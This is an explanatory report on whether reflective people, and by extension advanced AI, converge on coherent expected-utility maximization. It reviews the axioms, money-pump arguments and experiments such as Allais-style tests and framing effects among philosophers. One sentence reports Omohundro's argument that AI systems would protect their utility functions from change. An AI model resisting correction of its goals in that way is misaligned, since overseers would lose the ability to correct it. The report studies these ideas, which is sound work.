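# Whether reflective, intelligent people become coherent utility maximizers

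## What does it mean to say that reflective agents become coherent?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent who follows it has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical score, and assigns a probability to every way things might turn out. For each option, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form in 1944, and economists have usually judged the rationality of choices by it since then.

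People do not fit expected utility theory especially well, and few specialists think otherwise. The disagreement is about how reflection affects this shortfall. Some writers on advanced AI hold that any capable agent able to examine itself will find the inconsistencies in its preferences, see that they leave it worse off, and remove them, until it chooses just as the theory prescribes. This convergence claim is about agents in general, so it should apply to people, the most capable reflective agents anyone has studied at length. People can examine their own preferences, and some know expected utility theory well enough to teach it. If intelligence and self-examination push agents toward maximizing expected utility, some of that effect should be visible in people.

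### Preferences, utilities and four axioms

In this literature, to prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam is to find Bangkok more desirable than Amsterdam. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains what a person chooses. Many economists take it to be only a record of the choices themselves. This difference will matter later in the report.

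A ranking gives the order of someone's options but not how far apart they are, so decision theorists use lotteries to measure the distances. Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last, and can choose either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. They will take Bangkok if the chance of Cardiff is tiny, and the lottery if that chance is close to one. Somewhere in between, they will not care which they get. If this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, then Bangkok must score (1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 0.75. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 without changing what the person would choose.

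The calculation works only if the person values lotteries by their expected utility, which is the point in question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided assuming this by starting from four conditions on preferences alone.

Completeness is the condition that of any two options the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. It sounds innocent. But is it better for two more people to learn to read, or for two more people to live to sixty? Plenty of thoughtful people have no view, and having no view is not the same as finding the two exactly equal. (If preferences are just choices, the problem disappears, since a person who must pick will pick something.)

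Transitivity is the condition that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble involving it, however small the chance. Many people say they would not risk death for ten dollars at any odds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a road, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

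Independence is the condition that outcomes two options share should not affect the choice between them. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam should also prefer a coin flip between Bangkok and a week at home to one between Amsterdam and a week at home, because the week at home is common to both flips. The statistician Leonard Savage gave a closely related axiom, the sure-thing principle, for cases where the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs.

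Coherence means only that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in their representation theorem that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. In 1954 Savage published a counterpart in which the agent's preferences determine both a utility function and a set of subjective probabilities.

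This result does not imply that a coherent agent does any arithmetic. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. He approves every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every measure that costs more than $600,000, and nothing on his list falls in between. He may find it obscene to put a price on a life, but his choices fit a price of $510,000 or $590,000 equally well. Some philosophers think that a utility function measures something real, such as strength of desire. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) reports, regard it as merely a convenient way to represent preferences.

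The theorem also does not settle what anyone should want. A coherent agent may care about strangers, stamps or revenge. Philosophers disagree about whether the axioms are requirements of rationality at all. Most importantly here, the theorem describes only agents who already satisfy the axioms, and it gives no reason to expect that an agent who violates one will ever stop. Defenders of the convergence claim need such a reason, and they usually appeal to the money pump.

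### The professor and the dean

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent worse off by their own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length defence of the axioms, opens with an example in which a candidate considers three contracts in a dean's office in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in pay outweighs the difference in title.

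The candidate holds contract A but prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. The dean offers to replace A with C for $20, and the candidate accepts. The candidate then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate now has the original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean is ready to offer C again.

The simple pump fails against a candidate who knows all three offers in advance and reasons backward from the last. Such a candidate sees that if they accept B, they will go on to pay for A, and end up with A and $60 less. They would rather have C and be down only $20, so they make the first swap and stop, with something they prefer to the contract they came in with.

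*Money-Pump Arguments* concedes the point and changes the order of the offers. In the revised version of the dean example, the dean announces that the candidate may pay $20 now to keep A for good. If the candidate declines, the dean will offer B in exchange for A. If the candidate declines that too, the dean will offer C, and a candidate who also turns down C keeps A for nothing. The candidate again reasons backward. At the last offer they would take C over A, so declining B means ending up with C. They prefer B to C, so they would take B, which means that declining to pay now leads to B. They prefer A to B even at a cost of $20, so their foresight leads them to pay $20 for a contract that was already theirs.

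Money-pump arguments of this sort are most persuasive against cyclic preferences like the candidate's. Whether they work as well in support of completeness, continuity and independence is much more disputed.

### From losing money to changing oneself

A money pump shows that a certain kind of agent could lose money, but it takes several more steps to conclude that the agent will become coherent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential version of the argument in a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Yudkowsky and the researcher Katja Grace have since filled in much of the detail. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows.

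1. An agent whose preferences break the axioms will, in some situations, give up things it values and get nothing in return.
2. A capable agent notices such losses, or notices the pattern in its preferences that would produce them.
3. The agent would rather keep what it is losing, and the losses are large enough to deserve its attention.
4. The agent is able to alter its own preferences, and does.

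Repeat this for every inconsistency, and the end point is an agent that maximizes expected utility.

Omohundro's main contribution was to argue that self-improvement could make an AI more coherent than competition alone would. He observed that other agents already punish incoherence. People will trade in circles with someone whose preferences are circular, and in biological evolution rival species exploit one another's mistakes. But markets and natural selection can act only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. A self-improving AI that inspects its own design would consider every possible weakness, including those nobody has found yet, and would have reason to remove them all. Omohundro added that it would do so if this were "not too expensive in terms of resources", and much of the later argument is about that condition.

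People can notice that their choices are incoherent without knowing any theory. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, describes someone who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 more to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. This person doesn't need to have heard of transitivity to see that they have spent $150 and are back where they started.

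An agent that notices its incoherence may not want to change. Each payment bought the candidate something they preferred, so a stubborn candidate could conclude that losing $60 was fine because it was the sum of three good deals. Grace raises this possibility, and in a footnote to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she also doubts whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own lights, though she suspects that in practice such creatures often do. A candidate who did want to reform could break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and would then rank the contracts A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B. The dean could not exploit any of these rankings. Coherence does not determine which one the candidate should adopt, so someone sincerely attached to all three preferences has to give one up only because the three do not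 fit together.

Proponents admit that no agent with finite resources can be fully coherent across every possible choice. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents the representation theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility, but names the assumption of unbounded computing power as a serious drawback. Arbital predicts only that any violation that a human can foresee, and that harms the agent enough to matter, will be easy enough for an advanced agent to find and remove. A similar standard is fair for people. If the convergence claim holds for them, reflective people should be free of violations that are easy to see, easy to fix and harmful to keep, even if they aren't coherent about everything.

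Grace defends a weaker conclusion than Omohundro's in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the primary author. She sets out conditions much like steps 2 to 4 above and notes that any of them may fail. For instance, an agent may find its preferences hard to inspect or have no way to change them. She concludes that there is pressure toward coherence, all else equal, but that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". This pressure can work in three ways: the agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may favour coherent designs, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. Evidence about what people do when they reflect bears mainly on self-reform.

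Grace cites people as a reason for caution. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution and culture, humans remain "insistently incoherent" on the gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised to test independence. She does not think this settles much about machines, because computers have quickly done other things that took humans far longer, and because how hard it is for an agent to become coherent depends on how it is built. That seems right, but if the force toward coherence depends so much on how an agent is built, we can learn very little from the money pump alone about how strong that force is in any particular agent.

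Philosophers have also criticized the argument as a whole. In *Summary*, a digest of a paper by Adam Bales, Harris separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents who maximize it. Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the simple inference from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails, although he thinks the way it fails can teach us how to model advanced systems. The weaker claim that agents face some pressure toward coherence, of unknown strength, is easier to defend, and evidence about people is most useful for assessing this version.

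### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Before looking for that pressure in people, we need to settle what would count as finding it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes why this is difficult in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. For any agent, we can define a utility function U over pairs of a history of the world h and an action a, where U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and no other way of behaving scores as much, so the agent is a perfect utility maximizer whatever it does.

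The candidate in the dean's office maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to paying the dean $20 whenever the dean rubs his fingers together and 0 to anything else. A robot that lies on the floor and twitches also maximizes a utility function, one that assigns 1 to lying there twitching and 0 to anything else.

Shah's construction is effective against the inference that coherent agents will pursue goals in the single-minded way that makes some people fear advanced AI. It shows that behaviour alone can never prove anyone incoherent if there is no limit on what the utility function may range over. It does not make the axioms empty, because, as Shah notes, it assumes a world in which each action leads to a known result. That assumption removes lotteries and leaves little of the axioms except transitivity.

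A milder, everyday case is a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Grace replies that the traveller wanted a visit, so the airline has not pumped her for money. Being at home before the trip and being at home after it are different outcomes to her. But the candidate could likewise insist that holding A after trying the alternatives is a different outcome from holding A all along.

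Grace answers Shah that coherence is a relation between an agent's actions and its actual preferences and beliefs. She imagines two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the deadlocked couple has a reason to change something, and sooner or later they probably will. Similarly, an outsider can always invent a utility function that fits the candidate's choices, but a candidate who really wants money and doesn't care about touring the contracts still has a problem.

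That reply succeeds only if there is some way to find out what an agent actually prefers, and limits on the utility function are meant to provide one. *Money-Pump Arguments* proposes to treat two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. This blocks the candidate's excuse, but it requires a further argument about which differences a rational person may care about. Experimenters tend to use a cruder method. They decide beforehand that the outcomes are sums of money, or numbers of lives saved, and look for choices that fit no utility function over those outcomes.

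Such a test can go wrong in two ways. If the list of outcomes is too coarse, a person who cares about something the experimenter left out, such as regret or fairness, will look incoherent when they are not. If the list is too fine, nobody will fail. When the subjects are people, experimenters can at least partly fix this, without relying on their own taste, by showing people their choices and asking whether the difference between the two situations mattered to them. Suppose someone chooses differently when a doctor describes the same operation by its survival rate instead of its death rate, and then agrees that the wording should have made no difference. Shah's construction is no defence here, because by the person's own account the outcomes were the same.

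### What coherence leaves out

In everyday speech we call people inconsistent for not practising what they preach or for repeatedly changing their minds, but neither is incoherence in the sense of the axioms.

Evidence that people are hypocrites is not, by itself, evidence that they are incoherent. Suppose a man says that everyone ought to give a tenth of their income to charity, but gives nothing. He has poor attitude-behaviour consistency, meaning that he does not act as he says one ought to act. But he may rank every way of spending his salary in a perfectly consistent order, with charity at the bottom, in which case he is not open to a money pump. His neighbour gives a tenth every year but has circular preferences about cars, so she is open to a money pump even though she lives up to her principles. Hypocrisy may still be evidence about how readily reflection changes what people do.

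Values can also change over time without any loss of coherence. A woman who wants adventure at twenty and quiet at fifty may satisfy every axiom at both ages. The money-pump argument against cycles assumes that preferences stay fixed during the trades, since an agent who sells a house and later wants it back may have changed its preferences. Omohundro argues that AI systems would protect their utility functions from change, because an agent best serves its current utility function by continuing to maximize it. But this is separate from the claim that agents become coherent, since people might become more coherent while their values change, or keep their values without becoming more coherent.

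### Three reasons why incoherence might remain

If a capable, reflective person still breaks an axiom, the convergence claim has failed in that case, but the reason matters a great deal. The person may be unable to remove the incoherence, may be able to remove it but find that doing so is not worthwhile, or may not want to remove it.

If people cannot help being incoherent, they should at least regard it as a mistake once someone explains it to them. If they had simply not noticed the incoherence, the explanation should correct it immediately, though it may well return in a new problem with different wording. If they have difficulty changing, even a warning will not help much, just as knowing about an optical illusion does not make the lines look equal. Larger stakes should help little, but training, greater ability, or a pencil and paper might help a lot.

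People who find that reforming their preferences takes too much effort will also admit the mistake, but their violations should occur mostly in small, rare decisions and become less common as the losses grow. A candidate who loses $60 once in a career has little reason to reorganize their preferences, but would presumably do it if they lost $60 every morning. Defenders of the convergence claim already allow for this. Shah notes that a powerful agent might leave a failure unfixed because fixing it would not be worth it, and according to Arbital, harmless incoherence could persist in advanced agents.

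Someone who does not want to change will understand the argument against their choice well enough to repeat it, and stand by the choice anyway. This is a reflectively endorsed departure from coherence. Greater intelligence should not make it go away, and it should appear even among people who know the theory thoroughly. Raising the stakes may only make the person more determined.

The reasons also differ in what they imply about other agents. If people are merely unable to become coherent, that is weak evidence against the convergence claim for a machine with better access to its own workings. If people find that becoming coherent takes too much effort, the claim can still hold for agents that can correct themselves more easily or that lose more from their mistakes. Departures that people endorse after reflection are harder to reconcile with the claim, because the agent has noticed the inconsistency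 and could remove it, but has decided to reject the axiom instead.

The reasons people stay incoherent can be hard to tell apart. Someone who has tried and failed to change may say they never wanted to, and a person who sticks to a choice may not have followed the argument against it. Besides asking people whether they mind being incoherent, a researcher therefore has to check that they understood the objection, and then see what they choose the next time, when the problem looks different and more money is at stake.

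## Do people correct themselves when shown that they have broken an axiom?

In May 1952 Leonard Savage went to a symposium on risk in Paris to present the axioms that would form the core of his 1954 book. Over lunch Maurice Allais, who had come to criticize expected utility theory, asked him to choose between some hypothetical gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. Savage thought it over, changed an answer, and wrote in the book that he had "corrected an error". If the convergence claim is right, reflective people should generally revise their choices as Savage did.

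### Savage's lunch in Paris

Allais set his prizes in francs. The larger sums came to about $285,000 and $1.4 million at the exchange rate Savage used, according to Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*. Savage's book gives the problem in rounder and more generous dollars. The first choice is between these two gambles:

- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000, and a 1% chance of nothing.

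The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11% chance of $500,000, and otherwise nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10% chance of $2,500,000, and otherwise nothing.

Savage chose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, the Allais pattern. He thought many of his readers would do the same, and he could see why. In the first choice, a chance of a very large fortune hardly seems worth even a small risk of losing a large one. In the second, the chances of winning are almost the same, so the bigger prize seems better.

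No utility function fits both choices. In the lines below, u(0), u(500) and u(2500) are the utilities of the three outcomes, $0, $500,000 and $2,500,000. Each line shows one of Savage's preferences as an inequality, first in full and then after cancelling what the two sides share.

- Gamble 1 over Gamble 2: u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.89 u(500) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(500) > 0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0).
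- Gamble 4 over Gamble 3: 0.10 u(2500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(500) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(500).

The second result is the first with the inequality reversed. They contradict each other whatever values the utilities take, so caution about money would not make Savage's choices consistent.

Savage could see from the algebra that something was wrong, but not what to do about it. He persuaded himself to change his mind by imagining that a lottery with 100 tickets decided all four gambles.

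| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If a ticket from 12 to 100 is drawn, Savage's choice within each pair doesn't affect what he wins. He can therefore consider only tickets 1 to 11, and for those the two pairs are identical. In both, he is choosing between a sure $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.

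He also admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers, but the table gave him a reason to overrule that inclination.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that Savage already knew every prize and every probability when he chose at lunch. Only the layout changed afterwards, and he trusted the answer he reached with tickets more than the one he reached with percentages. He illustrated the error with a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks trifling next to the price of the car. If the man already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. Savage called the temptation a mistake, but he did not explain why the man should judge the radio as if he already owned the car.

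Someone who works through the ticket table and agrees with each step now has two opposed preferences about Gambles 3 and 4, one from each layout. Dietrich and colleagues see no guarantee that this person will give up the same preference Savage did, or that the preference won't return when they look at the percentages again. Savage approved of the ticket layout, and he had built his theory on tables of that kind.

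### Preaching to the unconverted

Early researchers tested this by talking to people. MacCrimmon (1968) held free-form discussions of several axioms with business executives, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026). *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) says this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to repair violations when prompted. But the samples were small, and the subjects had little or no money at stake. The experimenter also often steered the conversation, so an executive who gave way to an expert on decision theory may have been persuaded or may just have been polite.

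The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dealt with part of this problem in 1974 by presenting arguments for both sides. They gave 29 people Allais's choices, and 59% gave the Allais pattern. Those people then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr. S. The others, who had obeyed the sure-thing principle, read an argument for the Allais pattern, attributed to a fictional Dr. A. Everyone then chose again. Most people in both groups kept their original answers, and Dr. A's argument was slightly more persuasive than Dr. S's. That difference means little with so few people and only imaginary money, but the experiment gave no sign of a general movement toward the axiom.

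In 2024 the economists Humphrey and Kruse reran the test with 147 people and real payments. The two choices that mattered were mixed in with 28 others, and a random draw at the end picked one decision to pay out. From the start, subjects saw the prizes laid out by ticket number, much like Savage's table. Even so, 60 of the 147, or 41%, broke the sure-thing principle.

The software then showed each person their two answers with an argument against them. Violators read Savage's argument, compliers read Allais's, and everybody chose again. Of the 60 violators, 32 moved to the axiom. Of the 87 compliers, 31 moved to the Allais pattern and two broke the axiom in the opposite way, so the total number of violators went from 60 to 61.

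The mix of violations changed a great deal, even though that result looks like a draw. At first the violations were split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, which means taking the risk in the first pair and playing safe in the second. Afterwards 50 people gave the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. There is no well-known argument for the reverse pattern, and most people who had shown it dropped it once they read Savage, whereas the Allais pattern held up much better.

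Humphrey and Kruse took this as support for Allais, since 31 people switched from obeying the axiom to the Allais pattern and only 16 switched the other way. But the 31 came from 87 people who had first obeyed the axiom, while the 16 came from only about 33 to 42 who had first given the Allais pattern, so Savage's argument persuaded at least as large a share of the people it was aimed at. The experiment also gave subjects an argument for the Allais pattern and none for its reverse, which would by itself make the Allais pattern more common and the reverse less common. The firmest result is that 17 people gave the Allais pattern both before and after reading Savage's argument, while 54 obeyed the axiom throughout. Bayle and colleagues report that a 2025 follow-up by Humphrey and Kruse again found violations persisting after people had read the argument for the axiom.

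### Letting people choose their axioms first

Another approach is to find out which axioms people want to follow before they break any. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) did this with 110 people, most of them students at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, subjects saw rules drawn with coloured circles, each standing for an unknown gamble. They could let a rule such as transitivity determine one choice based on their other choices, or make that choice themselves. This decision could affect their pay. In the second stage, they chose among gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. In the third, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the gambles they had picked. They could change their picks, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

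Besides transitivity and independence, the experiment covered four other axioms:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: whoever picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is gone.
- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every sum, take it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share an outcome, replacing it in both with some other shared outcome should not change the choice. This is the closest to what Allais tested.
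- Consistency: make the same choice when the same pair comes up again.

Each axiom also had an opposite, which for transitivity was a rule that chooses C over A for someone who picks A over B and B over C. If people were adopting rules to please the experimenter or save themselves trouble, they should have adopted the opposites too. On average, about 85% adopted a given axiom and about 10% adopted its opposite. For independence, the figures were 83% and 14%.

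Wanting to follow an axiom did not make people more likely to follow it. Three quarters of those who adopted the independence axiom went on to break it. Across all six axioms, people broke the ones they had adopted in 30% of cases and the ones they had not adopted in 24%, a difference that could easily be chance.

These are the results of the last stage, excluding a few cases in which people changed something but still had a conflict, or gave up both the rule and their gambles.

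| Axiom | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the axiom | Changed gambles to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |

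When people resolved a conflict, they did it by changing their gambles 79% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, meaning that people would not maintain them once they understood the axiom and what their choices implied. This is the best evidence in the literature for Savage's side. But it is much stronger for some axioms than for others, and it is among the weakest for independence, the axiom Savage and Allais disagreed about.

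The opposite rules serve as a check. When people had adopted one and then broken it, they changed their gambles to fit the silly rule 20% of the time, so some people will conform to almost any rule they have adopted. People changed their gambles to fit independence only slightly more often than to fit its opposite (34% against 24%). In a later online study of independence with 500 people, both rates were 31%.

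### Which axioms do people come back to?

Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the original data axiom by axiom. They objected that the pooled figures gave extra weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many test questions, and that the statistics treated repeated choices by one person as if they came from different people. After correcting these problems as far as the data allowed, they found that people still preferred every axiom to its opposite. But people were reliably more likely to change their gambles to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They found no robust effect for independence, stochastic dominance, branch independence or consistency.

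"No robust effect" means different things for consistency and independence. People changed their gambles in 79% of conflicts with consistency, which hardly suggests that they reject it. But almost nobody adopted its opposite, so there were only seven conflicts to compare with. The null result for independence is more informative because the online study supplied hundreds of conflicts with independence and hundreds with its opposite.

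In March 2025 Bayle and colleagues ran a new online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only independence of irrelevant alternatives. Subjects who had adopted the axiom and broken it changed their choices of gamble to follow it for 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for those who had adopted and broken the opposite rule. The effect is real but far smaller than in the original laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. In the new experiment, 51% of subjects adopted the opposite rule, often alongside the axiom. It is hard to believe that half of them wanted to reverse their choice whenever an irrelevant option disappeared, so many were probably not paying attention or did not understand the diagrams.

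Herweg and colleagues suspected that the original design had made the axioms look too good, because it set them beside absurd opposites and gave no hint of why a person might want to break one. They ran a new version in Bonn with 237 people and four axioms: stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They left out the opposites, let everyone revise every choice, conflicting or not, and used gambles that give people a reason to worry about regret.

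In one of their problems, for example, the better gamble pays €0, €9 or €30 with chances of 38%, 42% and 20%. The worse one pays the same sums with chances of 42%, 38% and 20%. But a single random number determines the result of both gambles, and one time in five the better gamble pays nothing while the worse one pays €30. Someone who dreads that outcome may pick the worse gamble on purpose.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and doing so, and as intentional if the person ended up neither wanting to follow it nor doing so. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional. The share was 45% for stochastic dominance, 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence. If this is right, people are less committed even to transitivity than the earlier experiments suggested.

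But when Herweg and colleagues looked only at people who had wanted the axiom at the outset, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell to 13% for dominance, 43% for transitivity and 63% for branch independence. Leaving out everyone who never wanted the axiom biases the result in its favour, but counting them all as rejecting it overstates how many people do. Participants in these experiments showed that they wanted an axiom by letting it choose for them, and as Nielsen and Rehbeck note, a person who agrees with a rule and expects to follow it anyway has no strong reason to hand over the choice.

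### Rejection, confusion or deference

One interpretation of these results is that many people understand independence and reject it. Bayle and colleagues tend to favour this interpretation, and it is consistent with the choices of the 17 people who kept to the Allais pattern after reading Savage's argument. Some philosophers think such people may have good reasons, which a later section examines. The theorist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed that a person's behaviour is rational if they do not want to change it after being shown an analysis of it. By that test these 17 people were rational, whether or not they had understood Savage's argument.

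Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may not see that they have broken the harder axioms, even when the conflict is shown on screen. This is hard to reconcile with their other suggestion, that people knowingly reject axioms, because that requires seeing what an axiom forbids. The best evidence for confusion comes from stochastic dominance. It was the most popular axiom in the Ohio experiment, chosen by 90%, yet people left about half of their conflicts with it unchanged. They are unlikely to have thought of a reason to prefer a worse gamble. In Bonn, 52% of people broke dominance at least once when they could see how the two gambles' payoffs lined up. When Herweg and colleagues gave the same problems to another 112 people but listed each gamble's payoffs in order, nobody did. The list makes the better gamble easier to spot but also hides the outcomes a person might regret, so confusion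 and regret could each explain the result.

Some people probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired of revising. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that subjects left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise a given axiom and 40% at their last, though the difference may be chance. In a version where keeping one's own choice cost a dollar, and people therefore had more conflicts to go through, the share rose from 33% to 65%. For people this tired, the incoherence wasn't worth fixing, which is unsurprising when an hour's work paid about $14. A later section considers whether larger losses would change people's minds.

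Deference could also inflate the corrections. Humphrey and Kruse argue that it did not drive their results, because Savage's argument moved 53% of those who read it and Allais's only 36%, whereas people who were simply deferring should follow both equally. This rules out deference as the only explanation, but it could still play a part. Better evidence against it comes from Kruse's doctoral research, in which people who read both arguments switched about as often as people who read only the one against their own choice. In the Ohio design no expert argues for anything, but subjects do face a rule they have already accepted. This alone seems to have some influence, since 20% changed their gambles to fit an absurd rule.

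The online study of independence also measured how reflective its subjects were, using a common test made up of questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, ten in this case. Among subjects who scored below average, 36% changed their gambles to fit independence and 17% dropped the axiom, compared with 27% and 30% among those who scored above average. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive, and it concerns a single axiom. Still, it runs against the convergence claim, since the more reflective subjects were more willing to give up the axiom. People who changed their gambles to fit the axiom also made their first click sooner than people who dropped it, after an average of 28 seconds compared with 41.

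## Do framing, order and anchors still sway trained experts?

People who still make the Allais choices after reading Savage's argument may be rejecting his axiom. Framing effects are easier to interpret, because hardly anyone thinks that wording should decide a choice. A doctor who recommends an operation on hearing its survival rate, then advises against it on hearing the matching death rate, is unlikely to defend the difference. Experts who show framing effects have probably failed to notice or remove the incoherence.

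Few people would defend order effects or anchoring either. An order effect occurs when a person's answer depends on which question came first, and anchoring occurs when an estimate drifts toward a number the person has just considered. These effects do not by themselves violate an axiom of expected utility theory, because rating an action or valuing a house is not a choice between lotteries. But if someone's ranking of two options changes with the order of the questions, no single utility function can describe both rankings.

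### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

Professional philosophers train for years in spotting inconsistencies, and many of them teach the problems that psychologists use to produce these effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested them on pairs of moral dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, the bystander saves the five by shoving a heavy person into the boxcar's path. Some subjects read Switch first and others read Push first. These are the shares who rated the two actions as morally equivalent:

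| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophy PhDs with a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Opinions about Push are fairly firm, while opinions about Switch are easy to change. People who have just condemned the push tend to condemn the switch too, but people who have just approved of the switch do not go on to approve of the push. The order effect may come partly from people trying to be consistent. These subjects could make their views consistent in more than one way, and the order of the questions influenced which way they took.

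The philosophers also seemed to adjust their principles to match. Many ethicists accept the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. But when Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test three years later, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect may not be real.

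The order effect on judgments of the cases themselves did recur in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). The study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from slightly good to slightly bad. Philosophers’ ratings shifted about as much as those of the other participants.

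Subjects then answered two questions modelled on a problem by Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other subjects read about the same programs described in terms of deaths, so that 600 people will die under Program A. On the first question, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when they read about people being saved, and 79% when they read about people dying. The figures for non-philosophers were 43% and 83%. The 47-point gap among philosophers means that at least 47% of them would have answered differently if they had read the other version.

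Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of their subjects to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering. These subjects took nearly twice as long as the others, yet the wording and order affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew about framing effects (62% of the total) did no better than those who didn't. Neither did the 13% who claimed expertise on the subject, though they numbered only about 65, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But the order effects were, if anything, larger among philosophers who claimed expertise or stable opinions. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share who treated the two boxcar cases alike was 26% in one order and 56% in the other, compared with 42% and 52% among the other philosophers, though this difference between the groups could be due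 to chance.

### Did the philosophers really make a mistake?

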